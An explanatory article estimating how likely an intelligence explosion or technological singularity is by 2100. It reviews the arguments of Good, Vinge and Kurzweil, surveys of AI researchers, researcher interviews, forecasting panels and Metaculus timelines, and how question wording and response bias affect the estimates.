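# How Likely Is a Technological Singularity This Century? Probability Estimates and the Evidence Behind Them

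## What a probability of a singularity refers to

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer it. Forecasters mostly argue about one form, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster, until AI far exceeds human ability. Published estimates of the chance that this happens by 2100 range from under one percent to well over half. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about evidence. Another part, probably a large one, arises because people use "singularity" for several different events and often give no number.

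### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil claimed

The core argument comes from the British statistician Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument starts from a machine already well beyond human ability. Good thought it "fairly probable" that engineers who could build a human-level machine could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He considered it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

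The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the event. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge quoted John von Neumann's earlier remark about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and AI only one way to achieve it. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might never come, because hardware progress would level off if nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it.

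In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) extrapolated from trends to describe a future period in which technological change is so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate at which society replaces its basic technical approaches doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite but would look vertical to anyone with an unenhanced brain. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. There he treated machines that match human intelligence as a precursor, and placed the singularity at the later stage when machines redesign themselves faster than unaided people can follow.

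The word "singularity" covers at least three claims: that AI will improve AI, that prediction fails beyond a certain horizon, and that technological progress or economic growth will speed up sharply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, drew nearly the same distinctions in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He pointed out that the claims support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will look like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts both the claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unpredictable and the claim that progress would speed up once machines did the research.

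Some of these claims are easier to assign a probability to than others. The prediction horizon concerns the limits of human foresight, and it is hard to say what observation would show that people had reached it. A jump in economic growth can be measured, but it could have more than one possible cause. An intelligence explosion is defined by both a cause and an outcome, so it is the best suited to a probability estimate, and most serious estimates are about it or something close to it.

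People still use the term loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance could agree with that description.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as a hypothesized end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion or a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term even for cases in which AI speeds up AI research by some fixed multiple, or in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Evidence that AI systems help to build their successors is therefore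 evidence of recursive self-improvement, but it does not by itself show that an explosion will follow.

Mathematicians also use "singularity" for a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. Some models of AI research produce such a curve under certain conditions, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects reality to follow it to infinity. An intelligence explosion requires only a steep rise that lasts long enough for AI to far exceed human ability.

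### Credences, and what "likely" leaves out

A probability of an intelligence explosion is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number. An insurer can measure a frequency by counting houses and finding that 2% of a certain kind flood each year, but nobody can do the same for intelligence explosions, because none has happened and we have no comparable civilizations to check. Good, writing about how a machine might recall information, called estimating the probabilities "of events that have never occurred" one of the main difficulties of that subject.

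A credence still has a definite meaning. Somebody with a credence of 20% in a claim should value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at about $20. Two people with different information can reasonably hold different credences. Once a forecaster has answered many questions, her credences can be checked against frequencies. About one in five of the events to which she gave 20% should have happened. This check works well for questions that resolve within months, but the question of whether an explosion happens by 2100 has only one outcome, and most of today's forecasters will not live to see it scored.

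The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but this tells us little about the quality of Good's forecast, because "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%. If he meant 51%, the miss is almost no evidence against his judgment, and if he meant 95%, it is substantial evidence. Good did define the event and set a deadline. Vinge gave a window, which remains open until 2030, but he expressed his confidence with the word "surprised" rather than a probability. Kurzweil named a year, but what should count as the event is unclear. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, objected that it is unclear why the singularity should fall when machine intelligence reaches a billion times that of all humanity, and why the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count.

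Calling a singularity "likely" or "unlikely" can leave the probability, the deadline and the definition of the event unclear. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how well such words convey a probability. They showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The answers overlapped with the official ranges for those phrases by 32% on average when readers saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the phrase. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a pop-up note helped much, and people were least consistent about "unlikely".

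The 32% somewhat overstates the confusion because overlap is a strict measure. A reader who answers 1–15% where the official range is 5–20% scores only a little over half. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 studies of 52 probability expressions and found broad agreement from one population to another for most of them. A group's average reading of "unlikely" is therefore fairly stable, even though an individual's may not be. Official bodies also disagree. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range for "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO.

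Earlier research cited by Wintle and colleagues found that readers interpret words like "unlikely" differently depending on context, including how severe the consequences would be. This calls for extra caution here, because few events would have consequences as large as an intelligence explosion. A researcher who calls one "unlikely" might mean 2% or 35%, a difference that would presumably matter to a government.

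### Splitting the probability in two

Most disagreements become easier to locate after one piece of bookkeeping:

**P(explosion by 2100) = P(human-level AI by 2100) × P(explosion by 2100, given human-level AI by then)**

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of an explosion given that human-level AI has arrived. In general the formula would also need a term for an explosion without human-level AI, but that term is zero here because an intelligence explosion ends far above human ability, and AI must pass through human level to get there. The calculation therefore excludes Vinge's other routes, through biology or a merger of people with machines.

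In a made-up example, two people both give human-level AI by 2100 a 90% chance. One thinks that, if it arrives, there is a 10% chance that an explosion follows by 2100, so her overall estimate is 90% × 10% = 9%. The other puts that conditional chance at 50%, so his overall estimate is 90% × 50% = 45%. They agree about human-level AI, but she would call an explosion very unlikely and he would call it close to even. A third person who shares the 90% but puts the conditional chance at 80% gets 72%, which all three official scales above count as "likely".

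By the same arithmetic, certainty about human-level AI would raise the 9% estimate only to 10%. Once people mostly agree that human-level AI will come this century, nearly all the remaining disagreement is about the conditional chance that a singularity follows. Surveys of AI researchers provide more evidence about human-level AI itself, while models of AI research and philosophical arguments such as David Chalmers's mainly concern what happens afterwards.

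Good's essay more or less makes this distinction. He was certain that ultraintelligence would lead to an explosion, but only "fairly" confident that a machine of ordinary human ability would lead to ultraintelligence. His probability of an explosion given human-level AI should therefore be read as well below one, despite his use of "unquestionably".

The conditional chance also depends on how long before the 2100 deadline human-level AI arrives. Arrival in 2035 leaves 65 years for an explosion, while arrival in 2095 leaves only five. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone assumes human-level AI will arrive this century and thinks early and late arrival are equally likely. She gives an explosion by 2100 a 60% chance if arrival is early and a 20% chance if it is late, so her conditional chance is the average, 40%. If new evidence persuades her that human-level AI will arrive early, her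 conditional chance rises to 60%, even though she has learned nothing new about how explosions work.

### How forecasters define the outcome

Most published forecasts are about related events that are easier to define than an "intelligence explosion by 2100". Two of the milestones below come from AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, and others come from surveys of AI researchers and from economics.

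| Outcome | What has to happen | How strict it is | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (surveys) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Very broad in its tasks; needs no acceleration | Respondents assume no major negative disruption to science |
| The explosion argument (surveys) | The argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct" | Has no deadline; asks about an argument rather than an event | Not part of the definition |
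| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Narrow: AI research alone | Depends on the forecast: a model usually lets progress run, while an overall judgment can allow for a pause |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Much broader than SAR; leaves out physical work | As for SAR |
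| Software intelligence explosion | AI progress keeps accelerating with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed | Strict about the cause; sets no end point | Calculations of whether the loop sustains itself assume none |
| Explosive growth | World output grows about ten times faster than in recent decades, often set at 30% a year or more | Strict about effects; leaves the cause open | Growth models leave it out unless the modeller adds it |

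These outcomes need not occur in a fixed order. SAR could arrive years before high-level machine intelligence, since a system could excel at AI research while robots still struggled with plumbing. Explosive economic growth might lag far behind an explosion in AI ability if construction, regulation or human habit held the economy back. It might also happen without an explosion in ability, driven by huge numbers of AI systems that work at roughly human level and never get much better. The two-part formula gives a sound answer only if "human-level AI" means the same thing in both parts. Multiplying the surveyed chance of high-level machine intelligence by an estimated chance of an explosion given SAR does not give the probability of any defined event, because the two estimates concern different milestones.

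Someone can reject a software intelligence explosion and still think an intelligence explosion by 2100 fairly probable. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two slower kinds. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI has to improve chip technology as well as software before progress accelerates, and in a "full-stack" explosion it has to improve chip production too. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires training a new model, while each cycle of the chip-production loop requires building factories. Progress could also accelerate on software alone for a while and then stall well short of the far-above-human level that a full intelligence explosion requires, so a high estimate for software-driven acceleration should not be read as a high estimate for a full explosion.

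The assumption about slowdowns matters because governments or companies might deliberately hold AI back. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance of an explosion by 2100 if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance that restrictions will prevent one for the rest of the century. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. The survey instruction about disruption to science does not mention a deliberate pause, so respondents may differ on whether it covers one. A pause of two or three years would barely change an estimate for 2100, but it could make a forecast for 2030 badly wrong.

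## Surveys of AI researchers

Several surveys have asked AI researchers what would happen after machines reach human level. The surveyors usually tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then ask how likely some dramatic change is within a set number of years. These conditional probabilities bear on the second part of the two-part formula. The same surveys also cover when HLMI will arrive.

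### Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012–13

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a poll that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They loosely defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Assuming HLMI would exist, respondents estimated how likely it was to be followed by a machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimates were 10% within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty years.

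The 75% figure depends heavily on who responded. The median for thirty years was 90% among participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, 60% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55% among members of the Greek AI association, and 50% among the hundred most-cited AI authors. The Oxford group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and about two-thirds of all replies came from people who had attended events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Only 29 of the most-cited authors and 26 members of the Greek association answered, so the medians for these two groups are imprecise, but they are probably a better guide to what working AI researchers thought at the time. The two-year medians varied by only 10 percentage points, from 5% to 15%.

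Some people who thought the subject was confused declined to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents by email, and three of them answered. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, although Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. They compared only predicted arrival dates, so the comparison doesn't show whether non-respondents were more sceptical about what would happen after HLMI.

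Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom also published votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 50 of 123 people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In their own poll, only seven people said that they would never give HLMI even odds. The more demanding wording at Dartmouth explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

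### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

A larger series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results from the 352 who replied (21%). Its definition of HLMI is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, covering every task rather than most professions.

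The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI, with an interquartile range of 1–25%. For explosive technological improvement in the same two years, the median was 20% and the interquartile range 5–50%. Grace and her colleagues summed this up as "possible but improbable". That fits the median answers, but at least a quarter of respondents gave explosive improvement a chance of 50% or more.

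AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and 738 replied (17%). In 2023, it widened the pool to six publication venues and offered each participant $50, and 2,778 replied (15%).

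AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains three questions about an intelligence explosion. For two of them, respondents estimated the probability of an outcome after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One outcome was that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence, and the other was that there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". For the third question, respondents read an argument that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". They chose one of five bands to show how likely they found the argument to be "broadly correct".

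| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves about ten times faster, within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions, within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

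The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) called these results "remarkably stable". That stability is odd because the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers apparently changed their minds about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about what would follow. Perhaps nothing that happened in those years was relevant to how an intelligence explosion would unfold, or perhaps many respondents had no worked-out view and picked a round number that felt like "unlikely" or "likely". The second explanation is a little more plausible because Müller and Bostrom's poll also found a median probability of 10% for far-superhuman machines within two years of HLMI, despite using a different sample and a looser definition of HLMI.

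AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so even the newest answers in the series predate nearly two years of AI development.

The thirty-year answers deserve more attention than they usually get, because a two-year window is far too short for judging whether an intelligence explosion happens by 2100. If HLMI arrived in 2047, the thirty years would end in 2077, and the median respondent thought that vastly better machines would more likely than not exist by then. Press and commentary tend to focus on the two-year medians because a sudden jump is more dramatic.

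Those thirty-year answers overstate belief in an intelligence explosion. The questionnaire defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did every job about as well as a person for a thousandth of the cost would count, even if its abilities never rose further. Steady improvement over three decades would also count, even without a self-reinforcing loop. The question about technological speed requires machine intelligence to cause the speed-up, but it doesn't require any machine to be far above human ability. The median probability is higher for faster technological progress within thirty years (80%) than for vastly better machines (60%), which would make sense if some researchers expect huge numbers of roughly human-level systems to speed up progress. None of the three questions combines the cause and the outcome that define an intelligence explosion.

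### The five answer bands and the 53% figure

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full distribution for the argument question, which 299 people answered.

| Answer | Range printed beside it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% |
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% |

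Press accounts have cited these answers as showing that 53% of AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely. That figure is the sum of the top three bands (24% + 20% + 9%), but the "about even" band starts at 41%, so it includes people who would have said 42% or 45%. The share who put the argument at 50% or higher is somewhere between 29%, if everyone in the middle band was below 50%, and 53%, if nobody was. The press therefore reports the maximum as if it were the actual share. Since the label reads "about even chance", many who chose it probably had 50% in mind, and the true share may well be closer to 53% than to 29%. Adding the bottom three bands in the same way shows that 71% of researchers consider the argument no better than about even.

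The statement also changes what the researchers were judging. They gave a probability that an argument is broadly correct, and the argument concerns what could happen if AI systems did nearly all research and development. Someone certain that the argument is correct could still give an actual intelligence explosion a very low probability, because they think that AI will never do nearly all research or that governments will prevent it.

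Estimating a single probability from the bands requires assumptions about where answers fall within them. If each person's answer sits at the midpoint of the chosen band, the average is about 44%. If answers spread evenly within each band, the median is about 43%, near the bottom of "about even". With 299 respondents, chance variation alone could move the share choosing any band by up to five or six percentage points. Respondents saw numbers next to the words, and Wintle and colleagues found that people read verbal probabilities much more consistently that way.

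### Why researchers look sceptical on one question and divided on another

In 2023 the median researcher gave the two-year outcomes a 10% or 20% chance, yet the median for the explosion argument was about even, at roughly 43%. Individual researchers did not necessarily contradict themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant only one of the three questions. But random subsets of one population should hold similar views on average, and the gap between 20% and 43% is too large to be sampling noise.

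Part of the gap comes from the length of the window, which is up to five years in the argument and two years in the outcome questions. The medians for a tenfold speed-up of technology were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. If a speed-up that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of starting in each year between those dates, the implied figure for five years is about 31%, which closes a little under half of the gap. The same calculation for vastly better machines gives only about 17%. These figures are a rough guide, since no respondent answered a five-year version.

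The two time windows also begin at different points. The window in the outcome questions begins at HLMI, when machines can do every task, including physical ones. The window in the argument begins when AI systems do nearly all research and development, which could come years earlier if robots lag behind software. A researcher who expects AI to speed up technology tenfold before machines can install wiring or perform surgery might give a low answer to a question about change after HLMI, because most of the change would already have happened. Answers to the outcome questions may therefore understate belief in an early explosion.

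Judging an argument also differs from predicting an event. The words "could" and "broadly correct" make the argument easier to accept. People can agree that such a feedback loop is possible and makes sense, and still think that chip shortages, slow experiments or regulation would probably stop it in practice. It's hard to say how much of the remaining gap this explains, since AI Impacts never asked a version of the outcome question with the same time window and starting point.

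People often compare the median probability given to explosive technological improvement within two years (20%) with the share of respondents who thought the argument at least as likely as not to be right (53%). These are different kinds of statistic, and comparing them exaggerates the contrast between scepticism about the rapid outcome and support for the argument. In the 2016 survey, at least a quarter of respondents gave the rapid outcome a probability of 50% or more. The comparable share for the argument in 2023 was between 29% and 53%. Researchers still seem to find the argument more believable than the rapid outcome.

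### How the wording moves the answers

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply (full automation of labor). An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys.

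Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they pointed to two differences in the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before answering about full automation, respondents first estimated dates for four specific jobs and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. It seems plausible that thinking about a surgeon or a priest makes full automation feel further away than reading the phrase "every task" does.

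One of the four jobs was "AI researcher", the most important of them for an intelligence explosion. In 2016, the median estimate of the time until machines could take over the job was 80 years among respondents educated in Europe, 109 among those educated in Asia and about 124 among those educated in North America. The same survey produced a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, even though HLMI covers every task and so would have to include AI research. Forecasts for automating AI researchers had moved earlier by 2022 and 2023, but the 2016 figures show that answers to related questions could be inconsistent.

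Estimates for this century depend heavily on which of two descriptions of nearly the same milestone researchers are given. The HLMI wording gives a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047. Multiplying that by the median 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years after that gives a 30% chance of such machines by 2077, before counting any later arrival of HLMI. The full-automation wording gives a less than 50% chance that machines reach human level by 2100, and most late arrivals would leave little time for an explosion before then. Neither calculation gives the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the 60% includes slow progress and cheap machines, and the figures come from different people.

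Answers also depend on whether surveyors fix a year and ask for a probability or fix a probability and ask for a year, even though the two questions are logically equivalent. In 2023, people who received fixed years gave answers that put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while people who received fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The explosion outcome questions all use fixed periods of either two or thirty years. Nobody has tested whether the same effect applies to them, but if it does, respondents would have sounded less sceptical had AI Impacts asked how many years after HLMI they would expect a 50% chance of a speed-up.

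Grace and colleagues list these effects as a reason to doubt the accuracy of their own survey. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked and whether they first saw examples of low-probability events. They respond that AI researchers have more quantitative training and might be less easily swayed, and that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when the errors are independent, but a wording effect pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it.

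### Who replied

Around four in five of the invited researchers did not respond to the 2016 survey, and 85% did not respond in 2023. Low response is common in large surveys of specialists, but it could make the results seriously wrong. In 2023, 29% of respondents rated the explosion argument "likely" or "quite likely". If nonrespondents would have chosen those ratings half as often, the share among everyone invited would be about 17%.

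In 2023, Grace and colleagues described the topic to invitees only as the future of AI progress, so that views on superintelligence would have less influence on who took part, though their emails linked to earlier surveys. They also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with forecasts about HLMI, so the team concluded that participation bias was unlikely to be strong.

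The surveyors made a similar comparison in 2016. Respondents had an average of about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. The surveyors called these differences small, which understates them. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected HLMI, so the differences may not have biased the timing forecasts. But such comparisons can only rule out bias linked to measured characteristics. Two researchers with the same job, age and citation count can differ in whether they find the idea of an intelligence explosion fascinating or silly, and that could well affect whether they spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI.

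The best evidence that committed believers did not dominate the sample is that in 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10.3% about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But around nine in ten had therefore not thought about the subject in depth, and they had about 16 minutes for the whole questionnaire. Their answers are better evidence of the first impressions of technically informed people than of considered judgments about how an intelligence explosion would work. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that expertise in building AI systems is different from skill at forecasting, a weakness that the Forecasting Research Institute's panels partly address.

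### Interviews about automating AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and most of the researchers had already thought about the subject. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. The paper's definition of an intelligence explosion specified that the process eventually needs no human help.

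Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same route, in which AI systems first become very good at programming, then take over larger pieces of research, and eventually run whole research projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth. In this group, at least, accepting recursive self-improvement did not mean expecting an explosion, which helps explain why a similar population could give the explosion argument about even odds and a rapid outcome much lower odds.

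Participants mentioned computing power as a limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and choosing what to research, and they often expected the choosing to be harder for machines. A doctoral student argued that a few ideas account for most of the value in research and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise them in advance. If so, AI that could run thousands of experiments might still make slow progress because it couldn't identify the ones worth running. A researcher at a leading company thought instead that once models could reliably judge their own answers, human time would stop being a constraint.

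Opinions divided largely by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail firsthand. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and more sceptical participants noted that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so agreement among company researchers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

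In the large surveys, respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest. But one of the interviewees, a professor from China, said that people there mostly don't believe in an intelligence explosion and see AI as a set of useful applications. One person's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern that expecting human-level AI soon and expecting an intelligence explosion are separate beliefs.

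Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees, although they asked for people who would disagree. Field alone developed the themes from the transcripts, and an AI system, Claude, sorted participants into categories for the charts. Counts such as "16 of 25" therefore can't be generalized to all AI researchers. The study reports participants' reasons for belief and doubt, but the interviewers did not collect probabilities.

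Industry researchers were under-represented among the 2023 survey respondents. If they resemble the company researchers in the interviews, fuller participation would have raised the surveyed odds of an intelligence explosion. The increase would probably have been modest, since most industry researchers who publish on AI do not work at the few companies where belief in an explosion is most common.

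## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Organisers of forecasting panels and prediction platforms define in advance what would count as a yes, let people revise their answers or ask them again months later, and score everyone once the outcome is clear. They also combine the answers into a group forecast, often the median. Researchers who answer a survey, by contrast, usually answer once and never learn whether they were right. Panels and platforms should therefore produce more accurate estimates than the first impressions of busy researchers, and there is some evidence that they do on short-range questions. Questions about the rest of the century are harder, because most of these methods depend on eventually learning the outcome.

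### How scoring works

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. If she believes 20%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 5% because it sounds more sober, her expected score rises to about 0.18. Misreporting always raises her expected score by the square of the gap between the probability she believes and the one she reports, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

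By the same arithmetic, the rule gives forecasters little incentive to report their beliefs accurately when an event is improbable. Someone who believes the chance is 1% but reports 5% expects her score to worsen by only 0.0016, although she has overstated the chance fivefold.

Delay weakens the financial incentive to forecast accurately much further. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today, and a forecaster who correctly predicted an intelligence explosion would collect her winnings in a world where $100 might be worth very little. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nearly all research on forecasting concerns short-range questions because neither scientists nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result.

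Organisers can partly get around this by asking about people's future opinions, but that creates its own problems. In the first round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. The figure for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which is easy to misread as a 23% probability. A panelist who was certain that progress would fall short of "rapid", but expected a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway, would have answered 25%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* described the mistake, and the institute corrected its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

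### Forecasts of human-level AI

The institute ran its best-known study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions). Participants deliberated in four stages and, according to Rose Hadshar's account, had incentives to argue persuasively as well as predict accurately. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

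Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked LEAP's panelists about AGI, and it published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

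The 2050 date already assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying through by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that met this standard in law, programming and accounting but not in therapy would not qualify. However, the definition excludes physical work, which the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence includes.

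Even so, a system could meet every condition for AGI in this sense and then improve slowly for decades, without an intelligence explosion. The 80% is therefore an estimate for only the first part of the two-part formula, the chance of AGI. The panel's AGI question doesn't cover the second part, the chance of an intelligence explosion given AGI. Most of the panel's probability falls on dates at least 35 years before the deadline, so lack of time is only a weak reason to set that conditional chance low.

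People on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, expect general AI much sooner. One Metaculus listing from 2026 gives a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and November 2030 for the first "general" one, based on about 1,900. The middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Another listing from the same year gave August 2028 and October 2032, so the exact month means little. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033.

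Definitions explain part of the nearly twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the panel. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Metaculus requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. An AI could plausibly pass such tests years before it outperformed top professionals in every office job. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to follow questions about it. Nobody has put both definitions to both groups, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributes.

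### Forecasts of what happens afterwards

Few forecasting questions are close to being about an intelligence explosion. The most direct is from a pilot study that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

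The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Threefold acceleration meant that some two-year period before 2029 would see as large a relative increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown fourfold a year over those six years, it would have increased about 4,100-fold. Matching that in two years would take 64-fold growth each year.

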